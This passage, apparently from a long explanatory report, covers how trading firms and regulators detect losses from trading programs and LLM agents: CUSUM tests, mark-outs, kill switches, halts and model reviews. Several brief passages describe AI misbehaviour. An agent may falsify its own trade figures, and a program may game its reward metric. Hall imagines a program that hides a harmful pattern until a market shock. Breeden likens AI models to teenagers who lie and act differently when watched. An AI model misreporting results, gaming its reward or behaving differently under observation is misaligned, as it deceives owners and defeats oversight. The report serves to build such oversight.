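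Even the best test is slow to find the fault from the desk's daily profits. By an approximation from the lecture, a CUSUM set to give one false alarm every ten years would take an average of 5.6 years to find the $20,000-a-day fault, and the desk would lose $28 million in that time. Such a test would be of little use to a desk that changes its programs every year. The same test, applied to independent mark-outs and set to give one false alarm a year, finds the fault in about two-thirds of a day, after a loss of about $14,000.

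Thomas Philips, Emmanuel Yashchin and David Stein adapted the method to fund managers in 2003. Their test detects a fall in a manager's information ratio, which is the average return above a benchmark divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. According to *cusumActMgr*, the documentation of a program that implements the test, the test takes an average of 41 months to detect a drop in the ratio from 0.5 to zero. An ordinary significance test would need 16 years.

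That comparison makes the CUSUM look better than it is, because its threshold allows a false alarm every 84 months on average. At that threshold, about a third of still-good managers would trigger an alarm within 41 months, and an investor following 100 good managers would get about 14 false alarms a year. An alarm is a reason to examine a manager or program, but a poor reason to dismiss one automatically.

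A more recent test on real funds supports that caution. Morgan Stanley Investment Management's *When Good Managers Stumble* (2025) applied the method to share funds from 1993 to 2020, after adjusting their results for investment styles, such as a preference for cheap shares. When a manager triggered the CUSUM, performance failed to improve over the next three years only 52.8% of the time. The firm then compared each manager with a small group of similar ones. It advised keeping a manager only if the manager had beaten most of the group and the group, despite a good long-term record, had also done badly over the same period. This raised the accuracy of its keep-or-drop decisions to 59.5%. The firm was testing its own method, and it chose managers who had recently done better than most. Some of them had probably just been lucky, so a return to average results would look like a loss of skill.

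Changing markets cause many of the false alarms. In one of Bourazas's examples, a healthy process gives a false alarm every 200 results on average. If the standard deviation doubles and the average result stays the same, false alarms come every 15 results. If each result instead has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, they come every 38 results. An owner can reduce false alarms by dividing each result by the current volatility and subtracting what earlier results predict.

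Engineers also apply the test to a machine-learning model's input data, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) describes. For a trading program, this could reveal a faulty price feed before the losses are large enough to notice. It would also flag real market changes that the program handles well.

### Splitting profit into its parts

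Profit attribution divides a trading result by source. For example, the market maker that bought 100 shares at $99.95 and sold them at $99.85 after bad news lost $10 overall. It earned $5 from the half-spread on each of the two trades and lost $20 because the middle of the market fell by 20 cents while it held the shares.

The economist Albert Menkveld broke down the profit of a real high-frequency market maker in Dutch shares, which made an average of 1,397 trades a day in each share. It earned €0.88 a trade before some of its costs. It gained €1.55 on the spread, after fees, and lost €0.68 on its positions. That €0.68 loss combined a €0.45 gain on positions it held for less than five seconds with a €1.13 loss on those it held for longer. Someone who saw only the €0.88 would not know that the longer positions were losing money.

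Attribution can also shorten the wait. Suppose the $20,000 fault affects only the desk's profit from the spread, which has a standard deviation of $50,000 a day. The owner then needs 39 days of results instead of 15,500, and the desk loses about $770,000 before the test detects the fault.

Large American banks already do this. The Volcker rule restricts banks' trading for their own profit, and *Appendix A to Part 255* of the rule requires the banks it covers to report a profit attribution for each trading desk. The format published by their regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also divides the result by risk factor, such as interest rates or share prices.

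The results of a profit attribution depend on the categories the owner chooses. If a program buys mostly bank shares and the attribution has no category for industries, a good year for banks will look like skill. When bank shares later do badly, the attribution will show a loss of skill, although the program hasn't changed. Unexplained profit also deserves attention, since a growing amount may come from wrong prices or missing trades.

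### Running a simple strategy in parallel

An owner can also run a simple reference strategy on the same market and test the difference between its results and the desk's. Anything that moves both by the same amount cancels out. The table shows how long it takes to find the $20,000 fault if the daily results of the desk and the reference each have a standard deviation of $1 million.

| Correlation with the reference | Standard deviation of the daily difference | Time to detect the fault | Loss by then |
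|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.4 million | 123 years | $618 million |
| 90% | $447,000 | 12 years | $62 million |
| 99% | $141,000 | 15 months | $6.2 million |
| 99.9% | $45,000 | 31 trading days | $0.6 million |

A reference that is loosely related to the desk makes a loss slower to detect, because it adds its own noise. If the correlation is below 50%, the owner would detect the loss sooner by testing the desk's profit alone. The return on a share index is therefore a useful reference for an agent that holds shares in large American companies, but nearly useless for a market maker that ends each day with no inventory.

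A very close reference exists for some cryptocurrency markets, where pools of tokens trade automatically at prices set by a formula. *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (2022) compares such a pool with a strategy that always holds the same tokens but trades at the market price. If the pool sells a token for $100 while other exchanges pay $101, the pool falls $1 behind. Price changes affect both equally because they hold the same tokens, so the difference between them is a shortfall that can only grow. Comparing the pool with a different reference would mix random gains and losses into that shortfall. The model leaves out trading costs, which anyone running the strategy in practice would have to pay.

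A developer who updates a program often can use the previous version as the reference, giving both versions the same prices and news and comparing their trades. Two runs of the same version of an LLM agent may also trade differently, so the developer has to measure that variation first. If the old version only simulates its trades, it may record purchases that it could never have made in a real market.

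A parallel run won't reveal a fault that both programs share. If a faulty data feed makes each of them lose $20,000 a day, the difference between their results stays at zero. A parallel run can also raise a false alarm, because a program with no fault can trail its reference for years if the market changes in a way that happens to suit the reference's simple strategy.

### Losses that escape these tests

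All of these methods work best on a loss that occurs a little at a time. Suppose a fault costs nothing on most days but $40 million on one day in 2,000. Its average cost is the same $20,000 a day, but the chance of no loss in five years is 53%. Until the first loss, the mark-outs, the CUSUM and the comparison with a reference can all look normal. A stress test is more likely to reveal the risk in time than waiting for results, as with strategies that sell insurance against crashes.

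A gain in one account can also hide a loss in another, as happened at Two Sigma. Testing each account separately avoids this but causes more false alarms. With 100 healthy accounts and a 5% test, about five will look faulty. To keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5%, the owner has to run each test at 0.05%, which takes 2.8 times as many results to detect the same loss.

The tests also depend on accurate figures. If an agent supplies its own trade prices and calculates its own mark-outs, mistaken or falsified figures can make a losing program look profitable. The owner therefore needs to check the trades against the broker's records, get prices from an independent source and use a mark-out calculation that the agent can't change.

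Correct figures may still mislead if the program has learned to do well on them. A program rewarded on its one-minute mark-out may learn to favour trades that gain over a minute but lose over an hour. An owner can check for this by computing mark-outs at several horizons, including some not used in the reward.

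## Limits, halts, surveillance and model checks

A trading firm can act before its results prove that a program is losing money. It can test the program before release, block orders that are too large, cancel all orders at once or have somebody check the code every year. Exchanges and regulators add their own controls. These controls measure different things, so they miss different losses.

Many of these controls are legal requirements. Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, applies to American brokers that send orders directly to an exchange. The European Union's RTS 6, a 2017 regulation, applies to firms that trade by algorithm, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. Regulators sometimes amend these rules, so a firm needs to check the current text before relying on any figure in them.

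### Testing before release

RTS 6 requires a firm to test a new algorithm on systems separate from live trading. The firm checks, for example, that the algorithm reacts correctly when an exchange rejects an order. A person chosen by senior management must then approve the release. The algorithm starts with preset limits on its positions, on the price, value and number of its orders, and on how many securities and markets it trades. Once a year, the firm must test whether its systems can handle twice the heaviest message traffic of the past six months.

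Such tests show whether the program works as designed, but the design itself may lose money. The live program may also differ from the one the firm tested. Knight's new code was missing from one of eight servers, and Two Sigma's approved models took some of their settings from a database that a researcher could edit.

Tests are also weak evidence about rare failures. If a program fails on a fraction *f* of days, its chance of passing *n* test days is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *f* is roughly 3/*n*. A program that passes 300 simulated days could therefore fail on 1% of trading days, which is two or three days a year. An LLM agent also needs many runs of each test case, because its answers to the same input vary.

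In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall argued that trading programs built on neural networks need tougher tests. Hall sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system. He cited an experiment in which researchers altered a picture of a panda so slightly that people saw no difference, yet a neural network confidently classified it as a gibbon. A tiny price change might similarly switch a trading program from "buy" to "strong sell", and its manager would struggle to tell whether the program had made an error or spotted something real. Hall wants developers to search for inputs that cause such jumps, and to test programs in simulated markets alongside other learning programs.

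Hall also imagined a program that learns that it earns most when markets are unstable. It might trade normally for years and only make a shock worse when one arrives, so a test on ordinary prices would miss the problem. Tests would also need to be repeated, because later training can erase what a network learned earlier, including a rule against manipulation. Hall presented all this as a thought experiment about future programs.

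### Pre-trade limits

A pre-trade limit compares each order with a preset number and blocks the order if it is too large. Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to block duplicate orders, orders whose price or size looks like a mistake, and orders that would exceed a credit or capital limit. RTS 6 requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages. It also requires a throttle, which switches a strategy off after it has repeated a trade a set number of times. The strategy stays off until a member of staff switches it back on.

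A limit on single orders isn't enough. A program that is allowed to spend $10,000 per order and sends one order a second can buy $36 million of shares in an hour. If the firm also limits the program's total position to $100,000, the program has to stop after ten orders. The total must include orders that are still waiting to be filled, or the program could send hundreds before the first purchase is counted. The total should also come from the broker's records, because an error in the program's own position record would affect both its trading and the limit.

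Rule 15c3-5 keeps these controls under the broker's direct and exclusive control, with a narrow exception for customers that are brokers themselves, so an ordinary customer or the customer's AI agent can't switch them off. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. Under RTS 6, a firm may send a blocked order only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances, after its risk staff have checked the order and a named person has authorised it. At Citigroup, by contrast, the trader who entered the $444 billion order could dismiss warnings without asking anyone.

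Choosing a size limit takes judgement. If a firm's largest genuine order in the past year was $2 million, a limit of $4 million leaves room for growth and stops an order a thousand times too large. It doesn't stop a $2 million order that should have been $1 million, or orders of the right size at slightly bad prices, such as those of a market maker that loses a cent a share. A limit also has no effect if no program enforces it, as with Knight's $2 million account limit.

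### Kill switches

A kill switch cancels a system's unfilled orders and stops it from sending more. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unfilled orders immediately, on every market. To do that, a firm has to know which algorithm and which trader or client is behind each order. Its compliance staff must have access to the switch or be in direct contact with someone who does. Firms must also monitor their trading in real time, and alerts must arrive within five seconds of a problem.

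Somebody still has to react to the alert. Knight's unwanted position grew by more than $120 million with each minute of delay. An automatic trigger, such as a maximum daily loss or a maximum number of orders per second, works faster but sometimes stops a program that is working properly. A firm can let software stop the trading but require a person to restart it.

The switch leaves existing positions as they are. Suppose a program has bought $1 million of shares and is about to sell $1 million of index futures to protect the firm against a general fall in prices. If the switch stops the program between the two orders and the market drops 5%, the firm loses about $50,000 that the futures would have covered. Selling everything automatically can be worse, as Wang and Saxena found when they simulated stop-losses. Hall also wants each trading program to have stop limits and a kill switch, but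 he warns that many firms with similar stop-loss rules could all sell at once.

Retail brokers' customers have a simple version of the switch, and every platform Finder reviewed lets them disconnect an agent with one tap. After disconnecting it, the customer still owns whatever the agent bought and needs to check whether any of its orders are still pending.

A kill switch for the whole market is only an idea so far. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised it in *Agents of change* (2026) at a central bankers' conference in June. She asked whether regulators might need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

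She didn't describe how such a switch would work. If it stopped everybody, it would closely resemble the trading halts exchanges already have. If it stopped only AI agents, the exchange would have to recognise their orders. European order records include a code for the algorithm behind an order, but the code doesn't show whether the algorithm is a language model or a fixed rule. The switch would also stop any agents that were buying. In the 2010 crash, prices of individual shares fell further partly because some firms had switched off their programs and few buyers were left.

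### Price bands and market-wide halts

Once an order reaches an American exchange, the Limit Up-Limit Down plan restricts the price at which it can trade. The 5% band in Wang and Saxena's simulation is the normal one for S&P 500 and Russell 1000 shares that cost more than $3. Most other shares above $3 have a 10% band, and cheaper shares have wider ones. If a share with a 5% band has averaged $50 over the last five minutes, it can't trade above $52.50 or below $47.50. If the price stays at either limit, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

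A separate rule covers the whole market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, all American share trading stops for 15 minutes. The same happens at 13%, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The two smaller thresholds don't cause a halt after 3:25 p.m. Trading stopped at the 7% threshold on four days in March 2020. In the crash of May 2010, the S&P 500 was more than 8% down at its lowest point, but trading continued because the rules at the time required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones.

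The main advantage of bands and halts over a trading firm's own controls is that the firm can't override them. But they depend only on prices, not on who is losing money. A band would have limited the prices that Knight paid, but not how many shares it bought. A program that pays 0.1% too much on every trade never comes near the edge of the band. Because the band follows the recent average price, a fall spread over several minutes can also stay inside it, as the fall after the fake headline did in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

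Halts may speed up a fall if traders rush to sell before the market closes. In January 2016 China introduced a halt at 5% and an early close at 7%. The market triggered both on two of the first four trading days. On the second day, trading reopened after the 5% halt and the fall reached 7% within minutes. The regulator suspended the system that evening. Nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without it, but sellers had good reason to hurry because the thresholds were so close together.

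### Trade surveillance

Surveillance means checking orders and trades for suspicious patterns after they have happened. In spoofing, for example, a trader repeatedly places large orders and cancels them after trading in the opposite direction. RTS 6 requires firms to have software that checks all their trading for signs of manipulation and raises alerts by the start of the next trading day. The firm's own staff then examine each alert and decide whether to report it to the regulator or dismiss it.

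Most alerts are false because manipulation is rare. Suppose a firm sends a million orders a day and 100 of them are manipulative. If its surveillance software flags 90% of those and only 0.1% of the rest, it raises about 1,090 alerts, of which 90 are correct. A firm that raises the alert threshold to reduce its staff's workload will miss more real cases. RTS 6 requires firms to review the balance between false alerts and missed cases at least once a year.

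Surveillance software looks for behaviour that harms other traders. A market maker that sells too cheaply to better-informed customers breaks no rule, so its losses trigger no alert. Learned collusion is also hard to detect. The programs in the experiment by Dou and colleagues exchanged no messages and cancelled no orders. They traded less than competing programs would, which an observer could easily mistake for caution.

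A single firm also can't see the whole market. If a trader buys shares through one broker and bets on the index through another, neither broker sees both halves of the scheme. An exchange or regulator can combine the brokers' records, which could also reveal an agent that keeps losing money to the same account.

### Periodic model reviews

A model review examines how a program reaches its decisions. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC set out how US banks should do this in guidance known as SR 11-7. It defined model risk as the harm that can result from basing decisions on a model that is wrong or misused. Reviewers were to check whether the model's theory was sound, whether the model still worked as intended and whether its forecasts matched what later happened. The guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, have no stake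 in it and have enough influence to get it changed.

The Bank of England's equivalent took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. They must list their models, rank them by risk, have independent staff validate them and make a senior manager responsible for the whole process. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee in April 2026, refers to this guidance. Neither set of guidance was written for hedge funds, so a firm like Two Sigma could follow it but didn't have to.

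RTS 6 covers a wider group of firms, which have to assess their own algorithms and controls every year. Risk staff write a report, internal auditors check it and senior management approves it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed algorithmic trading controls in 2025 and found that some self-assessments lacked detail, and that some compliance teams had too little technical knowledge to question the people who built the algorithms.

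Firms normally review a model on set dates and after major changes to it. Managers can usually keep using a model with known weaknesses if they record why and restrict its use. Reviews can miss changes made between them unless the firm treats a new parameter, prompt or language model as a new version. When an outside company supplies the language model, reviewers can't inspect its training data and mostly have to judge it by its answers.

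Software that explains a neural network in simple terms offers limited help because, as Hall points out, the same explanation can fit several networks that behave differently. In his view, a manager who chooses a complex model over a simple one is responsible for whatever the simple explanation leaves out. He describes a safer practice, already followed by some firms, of using neural networks to discover trading signals and then building those signals into conventional programs that people can check.

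A code review can find a small recurring loss much sooner than an analysis of trading results can. If a yearly review finds a coding fault that costs a desk $20,000 a day, the desk loses at most about $5 million before then, whereas a test on its daily profits could take decades to find the fault. Early detection depends on reviewers being able to see the code and the model's author being unable to silence them, and neither was true at AXA Rosenberg for more than two years.

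### What regulators say about AI agents

Most of these controls predate LLM trading agents. According to Finder, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) warned in its 2026 oversight report about agents that act without a "human in the loop", and grouped the dangers into problems of behaviour, of permissions and access, and of sensitive data. FINRA suggests that brokers record an agent's actions, restrict what it can do and decide where people need to supervise it. The SEC's examiners planned to check in 2026 whether firms have adequate policies for supervising AI.

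The Bank of England has said more about the danger to whole markets, and its tone has changed in about a year. In October 2025, Hall told the Treasury Committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He named herding as a possible future risk and said that if the Bank became concerned, it would normally speak to the firms first and then to regulators.

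The committee later criticised the Bank for waiting to see what would happen. The Bank rejected this in April 2026 and said it was running simulations and scenario analysis, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In one of these projects, which Breeden described in June, the Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, to study which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She warned that agents that react alike to the same trigger could make markets more volatile under stress, especially if their objectives drift from the original ones.

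Hall returned to the subject on November 11, in a speech the Bank of England published as *Principals and Agents*. He warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and reduce the number of traders willing to buy and sell, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Two weeks later, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents, alone and in groups.

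The Financial Policy Committee believes agents still have limited use in the most important parts of the financial system, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee also said that agents could strain markets even if each one pursued its intended objective. This is consistent with the simulated crash in which hundreds of agents sold on a fake headline, each trying to protect its owner.

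In an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of the firms that answered the full survey used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. These figures cover all kinds of work, including customer service and research, so the share of firms that let an agent trade freely is probably below 2%. They also give every firm equal weight regardless of the money involved, though one large firm could matter more than a hundred small ones.

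Regulators have also considered building the rules into the agents. Hall suggested training a trading program on the regulator's rule book, the way Anthropic trained a model to follow a written "constitution". Developers would then have to test whether the program follows the rules even when a breach seems likely to go undetected. Breeden raised the possibility of adding public policy goals to an agent's objective. Neither proposal would replace a pre-trade limit, since an agent that follows every rule can still order ten times too many shares by mistake.

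### Should a person approve every order?

The simplest control on an AI agent is to require a person to approve each order. Finder advises customers to keep order previews switched on because they catch many mistakes before money moves. A customer who wanted to buy 100 shares will probably notice an order for 1,000, or an order to sell. Approval also prevents a malfunctioning program from placing orders faster than a person can approve them.

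Breeden said that existing rules were not designed for autonomous agents, and that having a person in the loop for all of an agent's actions is "unlikely to be realistic". She was speaking about shopping and payments as well as trading, and gave no figures.

Arithmetic supports her objection for fast programs. If a person needs ten seconds to check an order, a desk that makes 50,000 trades a day needs about 139 hours of checking a day, or about 18 people working eight-hour shifts. Prices would also move while the orders waited. Her objection hardly applies to an agent that places five orders a week, because checking them would take its owner less than a minute.

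Approval has another weakness, which affects slow agents too. The person usually sees the order and the agent's own explanation, which can be plausible even when the trade is bad. Few customers would notice that an options order lacks its protective leg or that a price is five cents too high. People also pay less attention when almost every order they check is fine. If one order in 1,000 is wrong, a customer who approves five a week will see a wrong one about once every four years.

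A short record of approvals doesn't show that an agent is safe to trade unattended. Interactive Brokers lets clients switch to unattended trading once they have approved ten AI-drafted trades. Even if all ten were free of errors, the agent's true error rate could be as high as 26%, by the same reasoning as for the 300 test days. The requirement gives clients some practice with the agent, and the separately funded account limits what they can lose.

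Despite her doubts about approval, Breeden insisted that a human must be accountable for the model, and compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching, according to Now Finance's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026). A firm can address both her doubts and her demand for accountability by naming a person who is responsible for an agent's limits and results but doesn't see every order. Approval then makes most sense for exceptions, such as an unusually large trade, a new type of contract or an order that could lose more than a set amount.

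### Who pays when an agent loses a customer's money

Customers who connect their own agent to a brokerage account normally bear its losses. Robinhood accepts no responsibility for what outside agents do. Finder found similar terms at three other companies. Webull provides its tools "as is" and makes customers solely responsible for checking order details. Public and SoFi leave customers to decide whether a strategy suits them.

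These terms don't release a broker from its legal duties, because American securities law voids any contract term that waives compliance with it. If a broker's own system sends an order twice, or its required limits aren't working, the customer may have a claim. The customer would still have to show, usually before an arbitrator, that the broker's failure caused the loss. The claim would be weak if the agent misread "sell 100 shares" as "sell 1,000 shares" and the broker carried out the order correctly.

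The company that supplies the AI model is harder to pursue, because it may be neither a broker nor an investment adviser. In June 2026, eight Democratic members of a US House committee wrote to the SEC that the firms building these agents have operated largely outside securities regulation, although the agents make important decisions for small investors. They asked the SEC to answer 13 questions by July 31.

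An American investment adviser that runs a trading program for its clients has a legal duty to act in their interest and can't blame the software. AXA Rosenberg had to repay $217 million because of a coding error. Hall holds a firm's trading manager responsible for what an algorithm does, just as the manager is responsible for what a human trading desk does.

Business Quarter reports that Britain's Financial Policy Committee regards liability and compensation for automated transactions as unresolved. Before anyone can assign blame, the firms involved must establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what it was allowed to do. A broker that sees only a customer's login may not know whether the customer or an AI agent placed an order. Some financial institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts.

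### Fast losses and slow ones

Limits, kill switches and halts work against large losses that happen within minutes, but they barely react to small daily losses. Suppose the desk with the $20,000-a-day fault has to stop trading whenever it loses $3 million in a day. Its daily profit has a standard deviation of $1 million and would average zero without the fault. A healthy desk would reach the limit by bad luck about once in 741 trading days and the faulty desk about once in 694, too close for anyone to tell them apart by how often trading stops.

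The table compares what each control does about a program that sends unwanted orders every second and about the $20,000-a-day fault.

| Control | Runaway orders | $20,000-a-day fault |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Can prevent them if the firm releases what it tested | Can find a coding error, but not a pattern that fades later |
| Pre-trade limits | Stop them within seconds if they cover the total position | No effect |
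| Kill switch | Stops them once a person or an automatic trigger reacts | Useful only after another check has found the fault |
| Price bands and halts | Restrict the price but not the amount | No effect |
| Surveillance | May raise an alert the same day or the next | Helps only if the trades form a suspicious pattern |
| Yearly model review | Too late | Can find it after a loss of up to about $5 million |

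To help catch slow losses between reviews, the firm also needs trade-by-trade mark-outs and a comparison with the broker's records. A program that sells unprotected options may look profitable for years and then lose everything overnight, when a kill switch has no open orders to cancel. Such a program needs a pre-trade limit on its largest possible loss.
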